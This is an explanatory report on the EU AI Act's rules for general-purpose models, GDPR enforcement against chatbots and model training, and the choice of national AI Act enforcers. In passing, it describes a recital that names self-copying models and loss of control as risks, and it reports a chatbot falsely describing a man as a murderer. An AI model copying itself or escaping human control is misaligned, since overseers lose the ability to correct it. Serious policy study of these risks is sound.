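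Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* noted that the Council's text excluded general-purpose systems from the law's scope. This resolved a question the Commission had left open. An employer who had GPT-3 rank job applications would have become the provider of a high-risk system. The exclusion took the logic of product law to its conclusion, since if duties depend on a product's purpose, none apply to a product without one.

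France reversed this in May 2022. Its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Providers would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not those on logging or human oversight. They would also have had to assess their own compliance and give information to companies that built on their systems.

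To apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, the drafters had to redefine "intended purpose" to mean the systems' possible use as high-risk systems. This would have made the requirements very hard to apply. The maker of a CV-screening tool can test whether it ranks applicants accurately, but OpenAI would have had to consider recruitment, exam marking, asylum claims and every other listed use at once.

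The French text exempted providers whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies, which makes sense for limiting paperwork costs but not for limiting risk, since a small laboratory can build a powerful model.

The Czech presidency kept the French structure but postponed its effect. The Council of the EU (2022) circulated a September draft that tailored the requirements to general-purpose systems, and Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reports that these provisions did not change before ministers adopted them. The requirements would apply only once the Commission had adapted them in an *implementing act*, a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under the control of a committee of member states. The Commission would have 18 months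 from the law's entry into force to adopt it. According to the Council's explanatory note, this procedure let member states "keep the final say".

Business groups objected even to this. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose systems contradicted the Act's risk-based approach and went beyond the Commission's draft. It asked for a full impact assessment first. This was a reasonable request, because none of the options in the Commission's 2021 assessment was designed for such systems. But the federation was also using the lack of rules for these systems in the first draft as an argument against adding them.

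Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ambassadors had agreed the text on 18 November, so the chatbot cannot have influenced it. Governments had noticed the problem of general-purpose models a year before the public did. Their solution still depended on the list of high-risk uses, so no special duties would have applied to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but could not sort job applications.

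### Parliament regulates the model itself

Parliament had more time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, placed duties on providers of *foundation models*. Stanford University researchers introduced the term in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.

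The article did not depend on anybody's intended purpose. Before putting a foundation model on the market, the provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, *corrigibility*, safety and cybersecurity, and have independent experts take part in evaluating the model;
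- reduce energy use, write documentation for downstream companies, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

In AI safety research, corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Article 28b used the word without defining it, and its drafters may only have meant that errors should be fixable. Even so, the article came closer than any other official text to a binding duty on loss of control. It also applied "prior and throughout development", so developers could not wait until release to look for risks.

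Product law still shaped the tools for regulating foundation models. The quality management system, harmonised standards, EU database and ten-year retention of documents came from the rules for high-risk systems, and Parliament extended the EU's general market surveillance regulation to foundation models. But Article 28b shows that legislators could depart from the concept of intended purpose within months when they wanted to.

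Its weakness was that it treated all foundation models alike, so a university team that published a modest open-source model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. It also demanded interpretability when nobody could yet explain in any detail why a large language model produced a particular answer.

Microsoft (2023) made a more general objection in its September recommendations to the negotiators. It argued that risks mostly depend on context and use, so a model provider should address only what it reasonably can during design and development. This argument largely holds for discrimination in hiring, but much less for a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, because only the developer can discover that ability before release and train the model to refuse.

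### The dispute of November 2023

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed a compromise with stricter duties for the more powerful models. Negotiators made some progress with it until November, when Germany, France and Italy rejected it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the rejection to pressure from domestic AI companies. The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both built foundation models.

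In an informal paper obtained by Euractiv (2023), the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Developers would publish *model cards*, short documents that describe a model. The governments argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to a Reuters report quoted by TechInformed. Haziyev's thesis attributes the Act's tiers to a dispute between France and a more cautious Germany, but the two governments now agreed on foundation models.

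The Commission then offered a weaker version of the tiered approach, and on 28 November the presidency sent governments a new text. This draft (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) used the term *general-purpose AI model* and divided such models into two classes. All providers would have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream companies, respect copyright and mark artificial content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

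The presidency described these as "only very limited obligations". A provider could meet them by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved. The draft was still much stronger than the three governments' paper, because a provider that did not sign the code had to prove compliance another way.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, after three days of talks. Lawyers and officials settled the wording over the following weeks. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the Council approved it in May, and the two institutions signed it on 13 June.

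| | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the fullest duties | All foundation models | Above 10²⁶ training operations, at least 10,000 business users, or by decision | Above 10²⁵ training operations, or by decision |
| Evaluation | Every model, with independent experts | Every model | Models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing |
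| Where risks may arise | Before and throughout development | Sale, putting into service and use | Development, sale and use |
| Interpretability and corrigibility | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Security of the model's physical infrastructure | Not mentioned | Required | Required |

The final text is stronger than the November draft because it sets a threshold ten times lower, requires adversarial testing, and covers risks from development. The lobbying led Parliament to give up its broad rule for all models, but it did not produce the self-regulation that the three governments had wanted.

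### From training operations to duties

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model.

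Regulators cannot read high-impact capabilities off a label, so Article 51 uses a presumption. A model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model processes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which by this estimate took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the final threshold. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the final threshold but below the one in the November draft, which matched the reporting threshold in a US executive order issued a month earlier.

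The count is cumulative and, according to a recital, includes later training to improve the model and generating synthetic training data. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's inputs and outputs, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. Under the November draft, having 10,000 business users was enough to make a model systemic. Under the annex, that number is no longer enough by itself, but the Commission must presume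 that a model that reaches it has a high impact on the market.

A big advantage of training computation as a criterion is that a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But it does not measure danger, and better training methods can give a later model the same abilities with far fewer operations. The drafters foresaw this and let the Commission change the threshold. If the Commission left it unchanged, the rule would cover a smaller share of dangerous models every year.

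Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not require approval before release. After the Act was adopted,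 experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the details.

### What came from the Digital Services Act

The AI Act's detailed wording is better evidence that it drew on the Digital Services Act than the two laws' shared use of the term "systemic risk", which could be a coincidence, since financial regulators use the term too.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to look for "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on, among other things, fundamental rights, public security and public health. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" and lists the same three interests. The November draft instead referred to a serious negative impact on "products, capital and services and the society as a whole", which is internal-market vocabulary. The phrase from the Digital Services Act was already in that draft, in a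 recital on elections and disinformation, and was added to the definition some time after 28 November.

Both laws require companies, whether platforms or AI providers, to assess systemic risks and then mitigate them. For an AI provider, these are risks that stem from the development, sale or use of its model. Another recital in the November draft, which the final Act kept, covers models built into very large platforms. Authorities should presume that the company meets the AI Act's corresponding duties through its platform assessment, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

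This is good evidence of borrowing, which is fairly easy to explain because the same Commission department was responsible for both laws. The November draft also said that the EU should build its AI expertise partly through synergies with structures it had created to enforce other legislation. Drafters had alternatives to the term "systemic risk", since Parliament's article on foundation models did not use it.

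The negotiators left out much of what makes the platform duties enforceable. Article 55 does not require a yearly assessment, an independent audit or publication of the results. The negotiators had no record of whether annual audits worked, because in December 2023 no auditor had yet published a report under the Digital Services Act.

The dangers described in the AI Act came from outside platform law. A recital lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes this list to international approaches, and the list has much in common with the debates at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Act puts these concerns of AI safety researchers in a recital, but its binding definition uses platform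 law's vocabulary, so help with a weapon has to qualify as a negative effect on public security or safety that can spread at scale.

### Why the stronger versions failed

The French proposal of 2022 failed largely because it applied the inherited high-risk requirements to model developers. Those requirements assume a known use, and replacing "intended purpose" with "possible use" did not explain how to test a model for every possible use. The Czech presidency implicitly acknowledged this problem when it postponed the requirements, since the Commission would first have had to work out what was technically feasible. Lobbying made the proposal less popular, but it would have been difficult to apply even without that opposition.

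That explanation does not work for Parliament's Article 28b, which had already dropped the idea of purpose, and lobbying is the better explanation there. Talks on a tiered system were making progress until three governments with ambitious AI companies turned against it, two months after Microsoft and others had objected. The difficulty of the subject also mattered, because no inspector in 2023 could have checked compliance with an interpretability requirement.

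The older structure gave the lobbyists a principle to cite. The three governments could say that the AI Act regulated applications and not technology because the Commission had written it that way in 2021. If the first draft had covered any product with foreseeable dangers, as the EU's general law on consumer products does, the governments would have had to argue openly that powerful models deserved an exemption.

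The negotiators were also short of time, because parliamentary elections were due in June 2024 and a law that missed them risked long delay under a new Parliament. Neither institution's formal position had contained a tier for systemic risk or a computation threshold, so the negotiators wrote this part of the Act in a few weeks, without an impact assessment or a public consultation on the wording. The threshold changed by a factor of ten between the November draft and the deal. Under these conditions it was natural to leave the difficult details to a code of practice, and lawmakers without any older statutes to draw on might have done the same.

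The final rules for general-purpose models in high-risk uses were close to the Slovenian text. The November draft would still have made providers comply with adapted high-risk requirements if deployers could use their systems directly for a listed purpose, but the final Act dropped this. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank job applications may therefore become the provider of a high-risk system. The developer must now supply documentation about the underlying model, which the Slovenian text did not require, but the employer, who knows much less about the model, is still responsible for the high-risk use.

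## 2023 to 2026: data protection authorities act on chatbots and model training

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Data protection authorities could act sooner under the GDPR, which covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever it is based. Large language models learn from text full of names, opinions and other personal data. The authorities already had trained staff and the power to order a company to stop processing such data, and campaigners such as noyb, the organisation Schrems founded, knew how to file complaints with them.

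OpenAI's lack of an establishment in the EU in early 2023 also helped national authorities act quickly. The one-stop shop applies only to companies with such an establishment, so OpenAI had no lead authority, and any national authority could act on its own territory.

### Italy stops ChatGPT for four weeks

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company behind Replika, a chatbot app that offers a virtual friend, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app did not check ages and gave children unsuitable replies. The Garante fined the company €5 million in 2025.

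On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, on four grounds: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, it had no legal basis for using the data in training, ChatGPT made false statements about people, and nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

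OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and in April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to training and have false statements corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. The service returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a more visible privacy policy and a form that let Europeans opt out of having their data used for training.

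The fine came only in December 2024, when the Garante announced a penalty of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis and failed to inform users properly (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). It also faulted OpenAI for not notifying it of the data breach and for lacking age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the period.

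The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the court annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. In February 2024, during the investigation, OpenAI had made a Dublin subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, so the Irish authority became its lead authority. The Garante sent the Irish authority the file on any continuing breaches but decided on the earlier ones itself.

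ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the annulment a procedural defeat that is in practice a defeat on the merits. If opening a headquarters in one country can end a case in another, any foreign company under investigation has a reason to open one and to choose the country carefully.

The Garante had the opposite difficulty with DeepSeek, whose chatbot attracted millions of downloads within days in January 2025. It asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored them. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). The GDPR does apply to a service offered to people in Italy, but an authority has little power to enforce it against a company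 with no office or assets in Europe. In June 2025 Berlin's commissioner tried platform law instead, reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act because it sent users' data to China. Apple and Google then had to decide whether to remove it from their stores.

### Ireland settles with X and Meta

In July 2024 users of X noticed a default setting that let the company train its chatbot Grok on their public posts. In August the Irish authority went to the High Court, the first time it had used its power to seek an urgent order. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August, and the authority dropped the case in September when X made the promise permanent. The court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. It opened another in February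 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

In 2024, Meta announced that it would train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. After noyb complained in eleven countries, the Irish authority asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused its plan in June.

The Irish Data Protection Commission had taken 41 months to draft a decision on Meta's advertising, but it stopped two training programmes within weeks by negotiating. Negotiation sets no precedent, and other authorities might have disagreed with whatever Ireland accepted. In its request to the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, the Commission (2024) wrote that the authorities had no common position on which legal basis could support training, or on whether a trained model still processes personal data.

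### Opinion 28/2024

The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* summarises the three questions it answers: when a model is anonymous, whether developers can rely on legitimate interest, and what follows from unlawful training. The opinion is not a binding decision, but if an authority does not follow it, another authority or the Commission can ask the Board for one.

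The first question is whether a model is anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Training adjusts a language model's weights and does not store the text in a searchable file, but researchers have got models to repeat names and phone numbers from their training data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, but the Board did not accept such a general answer. It considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from the model itself or that a user could obtain them through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must be able to document its case, for example by showing how it filtered the data and how the model withstood attempts at extraction.

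*Legitimate interest* is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. It allows a company to process personal data without consent if it passes three steps, which a chatbot developer would take as follows:

1. The developer names an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Building an assistant for users can qualify, while "future AI projects" would be too vague.
2. It shows that the processing is necessary. If it could build the assistant with fewer personal data, or none, it has to do that.
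3. It weighs its interest against those of the people concerned. This depends on the kind of data, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. The fact that a post is public does not settle the matter, because its writer may never have imagined this use. The developer can improve its position by skipping certain websites or by letting people object before training starts.

Armangau (2024), in *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use*, points out that the opinion leaves leeway to national authorities. They will use it in the third step, where two authorities could weigh the same facts and reach opposite results. Ireland had asked for harmonisation, but the opinion provides a common method that will not necessarily produce consistent decisions.

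The consequences of unlawful training depend on what happens to the model. If it still contains personal data and the same developer puts it into use, the authority decides case by case whether the breach also makes that use unlawful. A different company that uses the model must check how the developer obtained the data, and should check more closely if a regulator or court has already found a breach. If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the breach does not affect its later operation. The authority can still penalise the training, with remedies ranging from a fine to an order to delete the dataset or, if nothing milder would work, the model.

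One objection to this last rule is that a developer can break the law, clean up the model and keep the benefit. The fine is then the only deterrent, and a large developer might decide that the model is worth the fine.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta revised its plan after the opinion and announced in April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. The Irish authority listed the improvements it had obtained, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and measures to remove identifying details. It did not prohibit the training but asked Meta for a report in October.

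A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sought an emergency injunction, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May. Applying the three steps, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. It decided that the balance favoured Meta because the posts were already public, Meta had announced its plans a year earlier, and users could object or make their posts private. The consumer organisation also argued that Meta was combining data from Facebook and Instagram, which the Digital Markets Act restricts. The court disagreed because Meta was not linking the data about any particular person.

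The legal argument was weakest on sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions, and the Board had not addressed this in its opinion. One exception covers what users publish about their own illnesses, but not what they write about a friend's. Following case law on search engines, the court held that the prohibition takes effect only once the friend asks for removal. This reading is generous to the developer, because the friend will rarely know that the post exists.

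Hamburg's commissioner, who had been preparing an emergency order against Meta, dropped it a few days later. The ruling was provisional and does not bind courts in other countries.

### What these authorities can see

Most of these cases concern lawful basis, accuracy, children or sensitive data. Accuracy is probably the hardest requirement for a chatbot to meet. In 2025 a Norwegian man, supported by noyb, complained that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of two of his children and had mixed this false claim with true details such as his home town. A task force of the European authorities had already concluded in May 2024 that developers cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for such failures.

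Data protection law also applies earlier than product law. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a training text, explains that the GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data, while the AI Act regulates the technology. The GDPR therefore covers collecting posts that contain personal data and training on them, so an authority can intervene before a model is released, or when the company never intends to release it. The text also notes that the GDPR requires organisational safeguards, such as limiting how many people can operate a system, whereas the AI Act's duties for providers are mostly technical.

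But all of this depends on personal data. The GDPR would apply to a mediocre chatbot that sometimes recites home addresses, but not to a model that can help design a pathogen if that model passes the Board's test for anonymity. Nearly every frontier model learns from web pages that contain personal data, so an authority can usually examine its training, but that gives the authority no power over abilities that involve no personal data. An authority could order a developer to delete a dangerous model because its training was unlawful, but it would have the same grounds against a harmless model trained in the same way.

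### The data omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as two separate proposals. One amends the AI Act and is already law. The other, usually called the data omnibus, would change the GDPR, the cookie rules and several laws on data and cybersecurity.

The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Its main argument for the AI provisions is legal certainty. Under Opinion 28/2024, each developer has to show that its own processing passes the balancing test, and a new Article 88c would confirm that AI development and operation can rest on legitimate interest. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) considers this a gain because uncertainty has hindered European developers, but warns that other parts of the proposal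 could bring the uncertainty back.

Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the changes would mostly help large foreign companies, which already have the data and the lawyers. He estimates that the EU's simplification packages combined would save less than €12 billion a year, about 0.07 per cent of the EU's economic output. This is a fair reply to the claim about costs, but it does not answer the claim about certainty, which matters most to small developers who cannot afford a long dispute.

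The member states changed their position on the AI clause during 2026. In comments circulated by the Council of the European Union, Latvia objected that a rule for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. Agence Europe (2026) reports that the Council's draft dropped Article 88c in April, although the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had accepted the idea with safeguards. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* suggested that the deletion would preserve the legal position before the omnibus. This is largely correct, because developers could already rely on legitimate interest. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a group led by Germany got the planned agreement postponed at the end of June. Ireland then took over the Council presidency, and by September its draft had restored the clause as Article 88bis.

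The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, goes through the clauses, and the main differences from the proposal are these:

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Definition unchanged, but a new article exempts some recipients of pseudonymised data |
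| AI development and operation | Legitimate interest, with listed safeguards and an unconditional right to object | Legitimate interest, with the GDPR's existing right to object |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Exception for residual data | Exception for incidental data only; developers must delete what they find or, if they cannot, keep it out of outputs |
| Data breaches | Report only high risks, within 96 hours, to one EU portal | Same threshold and deadline, but national portals |
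| Cookies | Websites must respect choices set in the browser | No such duty; more uses exempt from consent |

*Pseudonymised* data have a code in place of the name. Under the Council's text, they would not count as personal data for a company that receives the coded records and cannot identify the people behind them. They would become personal data again if the company passed them to someone who could identify those people. This gives the Commission part of what it wanted, but governments had resisted changing the definition itself since February. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor thought the change would significantly narrow what counts as personal data. The entire GDPR and three decades of court rulings depend on that definition, so it is probably the most disruptive part of the law to change.

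Critics have focused on Article 88bis. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and says it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including posts written decades ago and data about people who have never used an AI product. noyb adds that the clause's safeguards provide no extra protection, because the articles it refers to apply anyway.

The second point is right, and the Council's text looks weaker than the Commission's. Under the existing right to object, a company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds, which it could not do under an unconditional right. On Cornelißen's reading, the first point goes too far, because the balancing test is part of legitimate interest and would survive. *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (Newman, 2026) reports that an Irish commissioner said in April 2026 that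 the authority can review whether developers apply the test correctly. The clause would still make a difference in practice, because a court weighing a developer's interest will find it harder to rule against training once the legislature has named training as a legitimate purpose.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany wanted an impact assessment first, but it was not defending privacy. It had pressed for an exemption from the GDPR for "low-risk" organisations and, according to noyb's *KI* (2026), had also asked to limit people's rights to obtain information and corrections from AI companies. Spain had wanted companies to justify any use of real personal data and to anonymise the data.

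Both versions would also make it easier for companies to refuse people's requests to see their own data. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) reports that the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection.

Parliament has not yet taken a position. In October, its negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand and the conservative Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Salla believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) notes that their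 joint June draft largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for individuals. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and trilogues can begin only after that.

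## 2024 to 2026: choosing who enforces the AI Act

Data protection authorities were the first European regulators to act against chatbots, and in July 2024 they asked for a large role in enforcing the AI Act. Most governments preferred other bodies, and six had not appointed anyone ten months after the deadline. Meanwhile, the EU gave the Commission a larger share of the supervision.

### Who supervises what

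National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as the CV-screening software in the earlier example, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, order changes and impose fines. It must also name a *notifying authority*, which approves and monitors the outside firms that carry out certification checks. A state with several market surveillance authorities makes one of them the *single point of contact* for the public and for other countries.

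For high-risk systems in policing, migration, the courts and elections, Article 74(8) requires governments to choose as market surveillance authority either their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, which come from the EU's directive on police data. For other systems, Article 70 applies a standard from product law, requiring only that authorities use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Hungary named its Minister for Enterprise Development as its market surveillance authority. Data protection law would not allow that, because it requires complete independence.

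Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models. It uses this power through the AI Office, which it set up in its digital department in 2024. National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a model but cannot act themselves. A European AI Board, with one representative per member state, advises the Commission and the national authorities.

### The data protection authorities' bid

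The EDPB's *Statement 3/2024 on data protection authorities' role* appeared on 16 July 2024, four days after the EU published the Act. The Board argued that data protection authorities already had experience of how AI affects fundamental rights. According to JD Supra, it wanted governments to choose them as enforcers for all the uses in Article 74(8) and to consider them for other high-risk systems that affect people's rights. It also wanted the chosen authorities to become the single points of contact. According to heise online's *AI Act*, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities had already sought a similar role at home.

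The best argument for having data protection authorities enforce the AI Act was that every member state already had one, with staff, legal powers and experience of investigating software, while almost none had an AI regulator. An employer using CV-screening software would also have had one supervisor for both the GDPR and the AI Act, which cover much the same conduct.

Governments had reasons to refuse data protection authorities this role, however. The authorities had few technology specialists, and Zhou cites a 2022 survey in which 77 per cent of them considered their budgets insufficient. Checking whether a medical device or a machine works safely also takes different skills from checking whether a company may use someone's data. A government that hoped to attract AI companies may also have preferred a regulator that had never blocked a chatbot, but this is a guess.

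### What the member states chose

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, tracks the national choices. Its entries for 17 June 2026 give the following picture of the lead authorities that governments had appointed or proposed:

| Lead authority | Member states |
|---|---|
| Communications regulator | Cyprus, Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden |
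| Digital agency | Denmark, Malta, Netherlands, Slovakia |
| Consumer protection authority | France, Latvia |
| Minister | Hungary, Ireland |
| New body for AI | Poland, Spain |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy |
| Data protection authority | Luxembourg |
| Not yet named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Luxembourg was the only country to propose its data protection authority as the lead. Elsewhere these authorities got a smaller role, as in Denmark and Malta, where they are among several market surveillance authorities.

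Most of the nine communications regulators already supervised online platforms in their countries under the Digital Services Act. This looks like path dependence, because governments gave the new work to agencies that had just hired people for similar work, despite having a real alternative that the Board had urged on them. The choice may have a simpler explanation in small countries, where one regulator often handles everything digital.

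Most governments also spread the work among several existing authorities. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found that about 67 per cent of the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway had a federated model, in which sector regulators each supervise AI in their own field. Another 27 per cent had a centralised model, and the rest were undecided. These labels are rough, since the study classes the Netherlands as centralised under its data protection authority, while the Dutch draft law divides supervision among ten authorities. Cabas Arráiz lists only 41 market surveillance authorities, whereas CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* presumably also counts the many inspectorates that already enforce product law.

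Four of the larger countries made quite different choices:

| | Lead authority | Data protection authority | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Inspectorate for digital infrastructure, as contact point | Joint coordinator | Draft law, April 2026 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | No lead role | Government bill, awaiting parliament |
| Spain | New AI supervisory agency | One of several sector supervisors | Agency working since 2023, law still in draft |
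| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Keeps its GDPR powers | Law in force since October 2025 |

The Dutch authority had coordinated algorithm oversight since 2023, so it already had a team when the government drafted the law. In Germany, using a single federal agency avoided dividing the work among more than a dozen state data protection authorities. The German bill also uses the alternative in Article 74(8) by creating an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency to oversee sensitive uses such as policing. Spain set up its agency before the EU adopted the AI Act.

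Italy was the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act. The Garante had done more about chatbots than any other authority, but the law did not give it a lead role. Italy instead chose one agency for market surveillance and another for approving certifiers, and both answer to the government.

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to choose who would enforce the AI Act. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). By March 2026 the European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, gave contact points for eight of the 27 member states, with three marked as awaiting final adoption. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had appointed both kinds of authority, twelve that had partly done so and six that had appointed neither.

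The delay mattered even though the duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun, because the Act's bans, for example on social scoring, had applied since February 2025 and national authorities enforce most of them. All 27 states had, however, named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. This was much easier because it mostly gave existing bodies a right to see documents. If lawmakers had made data protection authorities the default supervisors, every country would have had a supervisor from the start, though perhaps one with too few technical staff.

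### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces each change to the institution that proposed it.

The best-known change delayed the duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the Act's list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were available, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

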